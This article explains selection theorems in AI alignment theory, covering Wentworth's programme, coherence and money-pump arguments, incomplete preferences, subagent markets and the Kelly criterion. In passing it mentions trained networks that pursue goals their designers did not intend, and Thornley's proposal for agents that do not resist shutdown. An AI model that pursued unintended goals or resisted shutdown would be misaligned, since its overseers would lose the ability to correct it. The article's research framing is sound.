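# Selection theorems and what they prove about trained AI systems

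## What a selection theorem is and what it is meant to explain

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about the kind of agent that a process favors when it selects for performance. The process might be natural selection, competition among traders or the training of a neural network. The theorem shows that an agent that does well across a broad class of environments must have some property, such as consistent preferences or a memory of what it saw earlier. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), named such results in 2021. He hoped they would turn the theory of ideal agents into a theory of real agents.

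Decision theory describes an agent that holds beliefs as probabilities, assigns a value to every outcome and picks the action with the best prospects. Hardly anyone builds AI systems that way. Engineers choose an architecture and a score, and gradient descent then adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of them, in small steps that improve the score. The result is whatever parameters scored well, and nothing in the procedure settles whether the network contains beliefs or goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) points out that classical results in control theory show an optimal agent can work from a "belief state", a probability distribution over the situations it might be in, but leave open whether a capable agent has to.

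### Policies, environments and regret

In most of this literature, an environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. A policy is a rule that maps the agent's observations, and its goal if it has one, to its next action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) illustrates both with a corridor of five positions. The agent can move left or right, and stepping outward from either end takes it back to the middle. A left move succeeds with probability $p_L$ and a right move with probability $p_R$. If a move fails, the agent stays where it is.

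Now suppose the agent's goal is to reach either end and then return to the middle on the very next step. Failed moves on the way out only delay the agent, so it can fail only on that last step. An agent that always moves left therefore succeeds with probability $p_L$, one that always moves right succeeds with probability $p_R$, and no policy has a higher probability of success than the better of these two.

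Suppose $p_L$ is 0.8 and $p_R$ is 0.9. Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best achievable, here as a fraction of the best:

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{V}{V^*}$$

where $V$ is the agent's probability of success and $V^*$ the highest probability any policy could reach. Always going right has zero regret. Always going left has a regret of 1 − 0.8/0.9, or about 11%. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start and sticks with the result lands halfway between. Nayebi derives the general relation for a choice between two options: regret equals the probability of choosing the worse one, multiplied by the gap between them as a fraction of the better one. In the corridor, an agent with a regret of at most 1% can go left at most 9% of the time. So a bare performance figure already fixes something about the agent. It fixes less as the two options get closer, and if they are equally good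 it fixes nothing, because every mixture of them has zero regret.

Probability of success is enough to compare actions when an agent either achieves its goal or doesn't. When outcomes vary in value, theorists assign each one a number called its utility. They then rate an action by its expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If going right in the corridor used energy worth 0.2, on a scale where success is worth 1, its expected utility would be 0.7, and an agent that maximised expected utility would go left.

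### Wentworth's programme

Wentworth came to the subject from biology and finance. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, he describes how biologists say that the bacterium *E. coli* gathers information, keeps an internal model of its surroundings and makes decisions, but their equations contain only chemical concentrations and feedback loops. When the bacterium swims towards sugar, receptor molecules on its surface set off chemical reactions inside the cell that track whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling. The cell keeps swimming if the concentration is rising, but stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction if it is falling. Wentworth found no method for getting from this chemistry to the biologists' intuition that the cell is modelling something. The same problem arises with neural networks, which involve far more numbers.

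Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked why anyone worried about very powerful AI should study bacteria instead of ideal agents. Wentworth answered that the ideal agent is a limiting case, which humans come closer to than *E. coli* does, and *E. coli* closer than a rock. He said real agents provide evidence about what the limit looks like, and a real agent that does well without fitting the mathematics is a strong hint that the mathematics is wrong. His example was financial markets. Traders cannot reliably extract money from a market, and the standard theorems seemed to require anything with this property to behave like a single maximiser of expected utility, but markets do not.

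He set out the programme in September 2021 on the forum LessWrong, where he writes as johnswentworth, in *Selection Theorems* (2021). It opens with a question borrowed from programming: what is the type signature of an agent? In computer science a function's type signature gives the kind of thing it takes in and the kind of thing it returns. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" share a signature although they compute different results. For an agent, Wentworth breaks the question into three:

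- Representation: what are the agent's high-level components, and what data structure can stand for each? A goal might be one utility function, or a committee of several.
- Interfaces: what passes between the components, and between the agent and its environment?
- Embedding: how does this abstract description relate to the physical or computational system underneath? If the agent has a world model, which neurons or circuits is it made of?

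*Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction written for a student group's contest, illustrates these with cleaning robots. One robot polishes a floor, decides that the room would be cleaner without polish, strips it off and starts again. Its goal component takes in the current state of the room and returns a preferred next state. Such preferences can run in a circle, which a single fixed score for every possible room would prevent. The same robot, shown a photograph of another room, behaves as though it were in that room, because its representation of the world is just the current camera image. Another robot stands beside the mop repeating "pick up mop", because its decision component outputs English sentences but its motors need control signals. A designer who keeps whichever prototypes clean best will end up with robots whose type signatures avoid these faults, perhaps without ever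 having looked inside one.

A selection theorem, in Wentworth's deliberately rough definition, is any result about which type signatures selection will favour in a broad class of environments. It need not mention selection; a theorem about what all or most optimal agents have in common would count. Nor must it answer all three questions. A typical theorem assumes part of the signature, often tacitly, and derives another part. Several selection theorems already existed by this standard, including the coherence theorems (an agent that avoids certain losing choices can be described as maximising expected utility) and the good regulator theorem, which concerns controllers and models of what they control. Wentworth thought these results suggested similar conclusions and had many gaps. He expected most of the core ideas to eventually be unified in a small number of "Fundamental Theorems of Agency",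 possibly just one, though his case for the programme did not depend on this.

Wentworth wanted selection theorems chiefly to understand human values. Evolution selected humans, so theorems about selected agents might reveal what sort of thing a human value is, and he regarded ignorance on this point as the main obstacle to specifying what an AI should aim at. His second priority was understanding inner agents, which people produce by accident. A training process searches for networks that score well, and it may find one that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, possibly a different goal from the one its designers had in mind. A theorem might identify the conditions under which such agents arise and, more usefully, what to look for inside a network to find one. His lowest priority was agents people design on purpose, where a theorem might indicate which architectures are likely to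 work. He wrote that good enough selection theorems would go most of the way to solving the hardest parts of alignment.

The hope of finding inner agents depends on theorems about internal structure. In a follow-up, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth called internal structure the problem he found most interesting. He asked whether agents that evolve in complicated environments have separate parts for modelling the world, holding goals and searching for plans. He guessed that large agents in sufficiently complex environments do, and sketched arguments for this but gave no proof.

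### From a theorem to a trained system

A selection theorem supports a conclusion about a particular AI system only when combined with two other claims. The theorem itself is a mathematical result that agents which perform to some standard have a certain feature. The other two claims, which are not mathematical, are that some process selects for that standard of performance and that the system came out of that process.

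In the corridor example, it follows arithmetically from the probabilities given above that an agent that commits to one direction and has a regret below 11% must go right. Whether this applies to a given robot depends on how the robot was trained. If the trainers rewarded it merely for reaching an end of the corridor, both directions succeed with certainty, so training leaves the direction to chance. The arithmetic is still correct, but it doesn't predict which way the robot will go. The result also may not apply if the trainers rewarded the full goal but stopped training before regret fell below 11%. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem can force an agent to tell apart situations that its goals never test.

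In his response to Wentworth's post, Adam Shimi distinguishes selection mechanisms from selection criteria, which matters for the middle claim. A selection *mechanism* is a process, such as natural selection or gradient descent. A selection *criterion* is only a condition that the surviving agents meet, for example that no series of bets can guarantee them a loss. Every mechanism comes with some criterion, but the reverse does not hold, so anyone who uses a theorem built on a criterion must explain what in the world enforces it. Most existing theorems used criteria, which made sense because a mathematician can start from the feature to be proved and look for a condition that only agents with that feature satisfy. Working this way clearly risks writing the conclusion into the premise.

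Assuming a greater variety of environments also makes a selection theorem easier to prove but harder to apply. Selection can remove a flaw only in situations where the flaw puts a system at a disadvantage, so assuming more situations helps the proof, but the real setting must then contain all of them. Applying the theorem also requires matching its terms to the world, and Shimi thinks this is where most applications of theorems go wrong. For example, some coherence theorems assume a measurable resource. *Understanding Selection Theorems* notes that reproductive fitness, which looks like such a resource, is a useful label for living things and does not represent a direct physical quantity.

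A theorem about internal structure can at best show that nearly all the agents a selection mechanism finds have that structure, because almost any mechanism will sometimes find an ad hoc solution that performs well without it. Refuting such a theorem would require many successful agents that lack the structure and that the same mechanism finds just as easily. This is partly why Wentworth wanted to move from plain optimality to optima that are broad and robust. At a broad optimum, small changes to the parameters reduce performance only slightly. Gradient descent and natural selection both move by small steps, so they are unlikely to find a narrow peak surrounded by failures. At a robust optimum, performance holds up under small changes in the environment. If modular agents sit on broad and robust optima more often than other agents do, a theorem could describe what selection tends to find.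 That would be more relevant to trained networks than a description of the best conceivable agent.

### As-if, information and mechanism

Selection theorems and the experiments people compare them with support conclusions of very different strength, and "the agent has a world model" can describe any of them.

An as-if conclusion is that an observer can describe the agent's behaviour as if it had some component. For example, Leonard Savage's theorem in decision theory shows that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms of consistency behaves as though it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that picks its actions at random. An agent indifferent between all outcomes loses nothing by choosing randomly,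 and it need not have learned anything about its environment.

An information conclusion is that an observer can read certain facts about the environment off the agent's policy or memory. In the corridor, suppose an observer does not know $p_L$ or $p_R$ but does know that the agent's regret on the goal is at most 1%. If the agent always goes right, the observer can conclude that $p_R$ is at least 99% of $p_L$. Richens and colleagues put many similar either-or choices to an agent and prove that, if it is competent enough at goals with several steps, its answers determine the environment's transition probabilities to within a bounded error. They call these recovered probabilities a world model. They note that the result proves the model is encoded in the policy but does not establish that the agent uses it, for planning or anything else. A lookup table from goals to actions, filled in by someone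 who knew the environment well, would also satisfy the theorem.

A mechanism conclusion is the causal claim that an agent contains a component it uses to produce its behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) reached one in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, for a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network was "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no explicit component for predicting what its actions would do. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers, known as probes, to predict from the network's internal activity which way it would later push a box off each square. These did far better than probes that saw only the board, which suggests that the network had worked out the plan and the probes were only reading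 it. The researchers then altered the plan inside the network and could steer it into forming and carrying out a different one, which was the decisive evidence that the network uses the plan to choose its actions.

Without that last step, the finding would have remained an information conclusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that, in research on network internals generally, a probe may recover a variable that plays no part in producing the behaviour. Language models can encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require, and a probe's accuracy on a property is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depends on it. Researchers can test for this dependence by removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. A theorem about policies alone has no equivalent test, because two agents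 with the same policy can have quite different internal workings.

### How other researchers received it

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, rated selection theorems above other kinds of alignment research he had seen proposed, though he preferred studying particular routes to advanced AI. Some people had expected him to oppose the programme because he had earlier argued that coherence arguments do not by themselves imply goal-directed behaviour. In the discussion under the post, he said that such arguments need an additional assumption, such as a money-like resource that the agent does not value for its own sake. He found it plausible that the programme would give a better picture of how AI systems behave, but he did not expect a theorem deriving catastrophe from intelligence alone. Victoria Krakovna, reviewing the post later, called the programme one of the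 most useful directions in the foundations of alignment because it applies directly to machine learning. The programme does aim for this, but whether a given theorem achieves it depends on the middle claim in the chain.

The longest response came from a commenter called DragonGod, who compared selection theorems with complexity theory. Any algorithm that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items needs on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons in the worst case, whatever machine it runs on, and DragonGod hoped for safety guarantees that would hold across architectures in the same way. DragonGod's reservation was that theorems about agents might not cover the systems that matter most, since a language model trained only to predict text is powerful but does not fit the usual picture of an agent. DragonGod proposed to speak instead of "artifacts", meaning anything an optimisation process produces,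 from a human brain to the quicksort algorithm. Constructor theorems would derive what optimisation for a given objective produces, and artifact theorems would work backwards from a product to the objectives that could have produced it. A constructor theorem would have to address the link between process and product, which a theorem about ideal performance can leave out.

About two years after the post appeared, Thomas Kwa praised it for the lesson that any argument from coherence should ultimately be an argument about selection, but said he had seen little research on selection theorems since. Wentworth had conceded on AXRP that the name was bad and needed better marketing. Formal work has since increased. Richens and colleagues published their theorem in 2025, and Cifuentes extended it in February 2026 to agents that act at random or see only part of their environment. A month later, Nayebi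 adopted Wentworth's term and question, with results on memory and modularity as well as world models. All three start from an agent that already performs well and derive what follows, without modeling the training that would produce it.

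## Utility functions derived from avoiding dominated choices

The oldest candidates for selection theorems concern preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, introduces them with an example about pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Suppose an agent prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the swap. If it starts with a mushroom pizza, a trader can swap it for pineapple, then onion, then mushroom again, charging a cent each time. The agent ends up with the same kind of pizza and three cents less, and a hundred rounds cost it three dollars.

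Decision theorists call this a money pump. No utility function fits the agent's preferences, because onion would have to score above pineapple, pineapple above mushroom, and mushroom above onion. Any consistent ranking would make the agent refuse at least one of the trades. But there are at least six consistent rankings of three toppings, and the agent could avoid the pump with any of them.

Going round in circles is a dominated strategy because an agent that keeps the first pizza is three cents richer and no worse off in any respect. According to the coherence argument, which generalises from this case, any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies somewhere. On this argument, sufficiently capable agents will avoid such strategies, so they will behave like maximisers of expected utility. In the selection version, a process weeds out the agents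 that pursue dominated strategies. Generalising from the pizza example to expected utility maximisation takes several more assumptions.

### What the theorems state

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem is about lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each. An agent's preferences among lotteries fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

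- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent ranks at least one of them at least as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if it ranks $X$ at least as high as $Y$, and $Y$ at least as high as $Z$, then it ranks $X$ at least as high as $Z$.
- Independence: if it strictly prefers $X$ to $Y$, it also strictly prefers a chance $p$ of $X$ to the same chance of $Y$, when both leave it with $Z$ otherwise.
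- Continuity: if it strictly prefers $X$ to $Y$ and $Y$ to $Z$, then some mixture of $X$ and $Z$ is better than $Y$, and some other mixture is worse.

Under the theorem, three numbers determine every choice among the infinitely many lotteries over three outcomes. If the best outcome has utility 1, the worst 0 and the middle one 0.6, the agent will give up the middle outcome for a gamble between the best and the worst only when the chance of getting the best is above 60%. The theorem implies that preferences that break an axiom don't fit any utility function, but it doesn't show that an agent loses anything by having them.

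Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. To do this, he assumed a very large set of acts, including, for any two acts, every act that follows one in some states and the other in the rest. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Charlie Steiner objected that humans don't work like this, because our psychology limits which actions we consider. Losses don't appear in Savage's theorem either.

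Dutch book arguments do concern losses. Suppose an agent thinks rain is 60% likely and also thinks dry weather is 60% likely. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and collects exactly $1 either way. A bookmaker can arrange such a sure loss if and only if the agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, and a companion result covers agents that update their beliefs incorrectly on new evidence. But these results constrain only beliefs, so the pizza agent could have probabilities that follow the rules and still pay to go in circles.

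Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to what a selection theorem needs. Suppose an agent must choose a policy without knowing which of two circumstances it is in. Policy P scores 4 in the first and 0 in the second, Q scores 0 and 4, and R scores 1 in both. Choosing between P and Q by coin toss averages 2 in either circumstance, which dominates R. R is also not the best choice under any beliefs, because one circumstance must be at least 50% likely, and the policy suited to it then averages at least 2. If a fourth policy, S, scores 3 in both circumstances, nothing dominates it, and it is the best choice for an agent that puts the probability of the first circumstance anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4.

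Wald's result generalises this match. A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every circumstance a nonzero probability. The theorem therefore derives something that looks like beliefs from the avoidance of domination. But it assumes that the agent already has scores for everything. Such an agent already has complete and transitive preferences, so the theorem gives no reason to expect them.

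### Thornley's objection

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, reviewed these results and found no theorem showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about dominated strategies, Dutch book arguments do not constrain preferences, and the complete class theorem assumes two of the axioms at issue. Thornley traced the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility maximisation from avoiding vulnerabilities and, on Thornley's reading, overlooked the axioms of completeness and continuity.

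Money pumps are supposed to fill the gap, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book offers one for each of the four axioms. But his pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so the whole argument depends on the pump for completeness. Moreover, Gustafsson argues that rationality requires the axioms, whereas the coherence argument needs the claim that advanced AI systems will in fact satisfy them.

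In the sharpest reply in the comments, a critic objected to the title's claim that there are no coherence theorems. The critic wrote that coherence theorems are about what follows if an agent obeys certain principles, and that denying they exist because someone might reject the principles is like denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting. Thornley answered that under this definition the theorems exist but the coherence argument still fails. The critic also doubted that anyone believed the strong claim, since a powerful AI could easily break an axiom in some tiny way that never mattered. Thornley replied that he was arguing against a weaker claim, that every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

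Thornley is right about the logic, as anyone can check by reading the theorems. That leaves the critic's better challenge, to describe a highly capable and useful system with incomplete preferences that isn't obviously foolish. The answer depends on which premises one can drop without making the agent easy to beat.

### A resource and a fixed set of outcomes

The pizza pump works because the agent cares about toppings and money and nothing else. If it enjoyed swapping, three cents might be a fair price for the entertainment. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), took this thought to its limit. Let $h$ be the whole history of the world up to some moment and $a$ the agent's next action. For any policy that fixes one action for each history, define

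$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy earns 1 at every step, and any policy that acts differently earns less. So every such policy maximises some utility function, including the one that buys pizzas in a circle until it runs out of money. Shah concluded that coherence alone can't show that an AI will pursue goals in the sense that worries people. The axioms rule out little here because most of them concern lotteries. Without chance, they require little more than a transitive ranking, and an observer can always rank whatever the agent did at the top.

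In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez called this technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Shah's construction lacks the compactness people want from a utility function. It needs an entry for every history, so it is as long as the policy it describes and predicts nothing new. A utility function over toppings and money is short and predicts choices that nobody has yet seen the agent make.

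In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replied to Shah with a more modest thesis. An agent that cares about certain things does better by its own standards if it values them consistently, so incoherence gives it a reason to change. But behavior that looks like being money-pumped is not always incoherent. A tourist who pays to fly out and pays again to fly home ends up where she started with less money, but she wanted the trip.

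The tourist and the pizza agent differ in what counts as an outcome, which a selection theorem has to specify in advance. The selection process can help specify it. If a training process scores only end results, an agent that pays to go in circles scores badly, even if an observer could explain its behavior as a preference for going in circles.

Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) uses a setting of this kind, where an agent acts over several steps and only the final state has value. An agent's choices in this setting can be inconsistent. Suppose that at one junction it can choose a 30% or a 60% chance of ending up at X instead of Y, and it takes the 60%. At another junction it can choose 10% or 40%, and it takes the 10%. If each junction comes up half the time, it reaches X 35% of the time. It could have reached X 50% of the time by always taking the higher chance,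 or 20% by always taking the lower. Its choices therefore make sense only if it doesn't care whether it reaches X or Y.

The result depends on Wentworth and Lorell's assumption that all rewards before the final state are zero. If individual steps had rewards, an observer could explain both choices by supposing that the agent likes those particular steps. The proof also fails when the agent can't see the full state, which is true of most agents of practical interest. Such an agent may, for example, arrange its surroundings to store information for later, and it no longer makes sense to assign a value to each earlier state, as the proof requires.

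### Complete preferences

Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options but rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap. An agent in either state has no preference, though it can still pick one option when it has to. If it is indifferent, any improvement to one option, however slight, makes it prefer that option. For example, an agent indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. A preferential gap can persist after such an improvement. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where an agent may still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg.

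A committee of two is an easy way to get one. Its members score three options as follows.

| Option | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| A-minus | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |

The committee prefers one option to another if at least one member scores it higher and neither scores it lower. So it prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of the others. No single score per option can reproduce this, because B would have to tie with both A and A-minus, and then A would tie with A-minus.

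Individuals can also have incomplete preferences. *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler, 2025) describes how this can happen when someone regards several utility functions as reasonable ways to decide and those functions conflict. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats the possible incommensurability of human values as a reason to doubt that utility functions describe people well, and also questions expected utility as a standard for AI.

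Suppose the committee holds A and chooses arbitrarily whenever it has no preference. A trader offers B in exchange for A, and the committee accepts. The trader then offers A-minus for B, and the committee accepts again. Neither swap went against its preferences, but accepting both was a dominated choice, because the committee could have kept A, which it prefers to A-minus.

The pump makes this loss possible but not inevitable. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never settling for an option that you like strictly less than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, a committee that has given up A must refuse A-minus and keep B. Refusing leaves it no worse off by its own standards, because it had no preference for A-minus over B. Thornley shows that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades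 are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

Gustafsson gives a stronger money pump, in which the agent's preferences supposedly compel every step. It assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. That may be true of rationality, but the coherence argument requires AI systems to behave that way, and an agent that remembers turning down A does not.

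An agent that avoids losses can still miss gains. Say there is also an option A-plus that scores (4, 1), and the committee, which holds A, can swap it for B and then swap B for A-plus. If it trades only when it strictly prefers the new option, it refuses B and never gets A-plus. Thornley addressed this in a reply to John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), with a broader rule he calls Caprice. The agent discards any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something that at least one member scores higher and none scores lower, then picks freely from the rest. This rules out keeping A, so the committee ends up with B or A-plus.

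Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives general proofs for a related rule. An agent using the rule need not have complete or even transitive preferences, as long as no cycle among them contains a strict preference. The rule refines one that Bradley proposed for such agents in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Petersen proves that an agent using it avoids plans that leave it foreseeably worse off than another available plan would. The result also holds under uncertainty if the agent reasons backwards from its later choices. These proofs refute the idea that gaps in an agent's preferences must leave it worse off.

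A subtler worry is that the rule might gradually fill in the gaps in the agent's preferences, so that after enough choices the agent behaves like a utility maximiser. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay. He also proves that, for agents unaware of what choices lie ahead, no gaps get filled unless new options appear, and that even then the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how much gets filled. A critic of Petersen's post replied that, for agents that plan ahead, this only moves the filling-in to the start, when the agent picks its plan.

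Uncertainty adds a further difficulty. Suppose a coin toss has put A in one of two closed boxes and B in the other, and someone tapes a dollar to the left-hand box. Whichever way the coin fell, the agent is choosing between A and B with a dollar added to one of them, and a dollar is too little to make it prefer either. One principle therefore permits taking either box. But both boxes offer the same chances of A and B, and one comes with a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that an agent must prefer the box with the dollar. Selection would favor agents with that preference, because over many tosses an agent that ignores the dollar gets the same mixture of A and B and less money. The committee can avoid ignoring the dollar by comparing average scores. Each member's scores average 2 for the plain box and slightly more for the box with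 the dollar, so every member votes for the box with the dollar.

Thornley is interested in preference gaps as a way to keep agents from resisting shutdown. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) describes agents that have preferences among trajectories of the same length but none between shorter and longer ones. Their preferences are incomplete, so no utility function represents them. The hope is that an agent with no preference about how long it runs will not use resources to resist shutdown, and may still be useful while it runs. This proposal at least begins to answer the critic who asked for an example.

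### Internal state, subagents and markets

Thornley's policy works only if the agent remembers what it turned down, but the standard results also assume that the agent has no internal state that changes what it wants. In a review under Wentworth's post, DragonGod lists static, path-independent and complete preferences as assumptions of the coherence theorems, and observes that humans and financial markets don't fit them well.

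In 2019, Wentworth had made an argument based on internal state. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. Her preferences are inconsistent if the options are only cities, but the inconsistency disappears if "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" count as different states. She can never swap one of these states for the other, because she can't change where she came from. Her choices therefore can't reveal a preference between them, which leaves a gap in her preferences once history is included.

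Wentworth proposed representing such an agent as a group of subagents, each with its own utility function, that accepts a change only if no member objects. If the number of options is finite and the agent's preferences contain no cycles, one can always place the options in a space with one axis per subagent, so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when it is at least as high on every axis and higher on at least one. The smallest number of axes needed is called the order dimension, which is two for A, A-minus and B.

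Wentworth's main example was financial markets. The committee's scores correspond to the wealth of two traders with different tastes. At (3, 1), the market's holdings mostly reflect the first trader's preferences, and at (1, 3) they mostly reflect the second's, even if all the visible prices are the same. The traders won't vote to redistribute their wealth, so the market doesn't move from one division to the other by itself. No one can reliably exploit a market, but in general no single utility function over what outsiders can see predicts its behaviour. There are exceptions, such as a market in which every trader follows the Kelly rule for sizing bets. Wentworth described a market without such a utility function as having no representative agent, although a commenter under *Why Not Subagents?* thought that economists use the phrase when asking whether the market as a whole resembles its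 typical member.

Wentworth proved the representation only for choices without uncertainty. For uncertain outcomes, he conjectured that a system no one can exploit is equivalent to a committee of expected-utility maximisers, each with its own probabilities. He also conjectured that evolution would rarely produce committee-like behaviour without committee-like internals. He reasoned that a system made of subagents would still be made of subagents and free of cycles after a small change, while a small change to most other designs would introduce cycles. The proof doesn't support this conclusion about internal mechanism, because a single clerk with a list of permitted swaps would behave exactly like the committee of two.

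Wentworth later changed his mind about a more basic point and accepted that the subagents would sign contracts. He had defended the market example in a public debate with Yudkowsky and again in a conversation with Nate Soares, who eventually convinced him. Soares wrote up both discussions in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, and *Why Not Subagents?* works through the argument for contracts using the example of two friends who have to share a pizza.

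John scores mushroom 2, pepperoni 3 and anchovy 1. David scores them 1, 2 and 3, in that order. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. So they can get stuck with mushroom when swapping to anchovy and then to pepperoni would have left them both better off. Suppose that out of 100 occasions they end up with mushroom 40 times, anchovy 30 times and pepperoni 30 times. They agree that each will waive his veto at random, with the odds set so that 10 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 10 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. Anchovy stays at 30, mushroom falls to 30 and pepperoni rises to 40. John's total score goes from 200 to 210, and David's from 190 to 200.

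Wentworth and Lorell argue that whenever a system prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option, a contract like this will improve its results by its own standards. Contracts stop helping only when no such trio is left, and the preferences then fit a utility function. If so, undominated systems do maximise utility, and somebody could make money by arranging the contracts in any market that lacks a utility function. They present this as an intuitive argument and acknowledge its gaps. For instance, it assumes that both friends have the same beliefs about which offers are coming. A commenter pointed out that it also needs many reversible trades. Two people who would each rather be the one to survive a disaster can't average out their gains and losses over repeated trades.

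Thornley replied with a dilemma. An agent that can see the later offer will follow Caprice, accept the anchovy and avoid the loss without any contract. An agent that can't see it won't know it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth objected that real agents fall in between, because they look ahead but don't know which offers will come. Thornley answered by treating "swap now and see what turns up" as a lottery and applying Caprice to it.

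For a selection theorem the interesting case is the short-sighted agent, because something other than the agent may be looking ahead on its behalf. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or gradient descent could shape the preferences of an agent that never thinks beyond the next trade. Thornley accepts that this might complete its preferences, but only if the environment is lopsided. Suppose that half the time A is the wrong choice, because choosing B would later have led to A-plus, and half the time B is the wrong choice, because choosing A would have led to a better version of B. If the agent chooses A with probability $p$, its chance of a dominated result is

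$$0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$$

whatever $p$ is, so there is no pressure to settle on a preference. If the split is 60 to 40 instead, always choosing B brings the chance of a dominated result down from 50% for an agent that tosses a coin to 40%. Exact balance must be rare, so I would expect most environments to push short-sighted agents some way towards complete preferences. How hard they push depends on which choices come up and how often, and none of the coherence theorems has anything about that in its premises.

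### What perfect selection would deliver

Suppose selection removed every dominated strategy and all three premises held: outcomes are fixed in advance and include some resource that the agent values only for what it buys, preferences are complete, and no hidden state changes those preferences. If the selected agents also satisfied the remaining axioms, an observer could describe each one as maximising expected utility. This is only an as-if description, and it would also fit John and David once they had signed enough contracts. Arbital's *Expected utility agent*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, warns against sliding from "can be viewed as" to "is".

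Without completeness, the observer would need a set of utility functions instead of one. With hidden state, the description would also have to include the agent's history, and the more history it includes, the closer it comes to Shah's construction, which fits any behavior.

Even in the ideal case, the description would not determine what the agent wants, since all six rankings of pizza toppings would still be possible. It also would not guarantee that the agent's beliefs are accurate. An agent that is 99% sure a fair coin will land heads will pay up to 99 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on heads. The agent is coherent, because its probabilities are consistent and no bookmaker can guarantee it a loss on any one toss, but at that price it loses an average of 49 cents per toss.

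## Theorems that model the selection process itself

The bettor who spends 99 cents on a ticket that pays a dollar if a fair coin lands heads is coherent, but she will soon run out of money. Proving this requires tracking her wealth from one toss to the next, which the coherence theorems don't do. A few results do model the selection process, and the simplest concerns gamblers who reinvest their winnings.

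### The Kelly criterion

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bookmaker offers even odds, so that a winning bettor gains as much as she staked. She starts with wealth $V_0$ and always stakes the same fraction $f$ of her current wealth on heads. A win multiplies her wealth by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$, so after $N$ bets and $W$ wins she has

$$V_N = V_0\,(1+f)^W(1-f)^{N-W}$$

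Over a long run, $W/N$ approaches 0.6. Taking logarithms and dividing by $N$ therefore gives her growth rate per bet:

$$g(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f)$$

The slope of this curve is $0.6/(1+f) - 0.4/(1-f)$, which reaches zero at $f = 0.2$, so the best stake is 20% of her wealth. It yields growth of about 0.020, or 2%, per bet. If she stakes 50%, growth is about −0.034 per bet, so she slowly goes broke even though every bet is in her favour. The same happens at any stake above about 39%.

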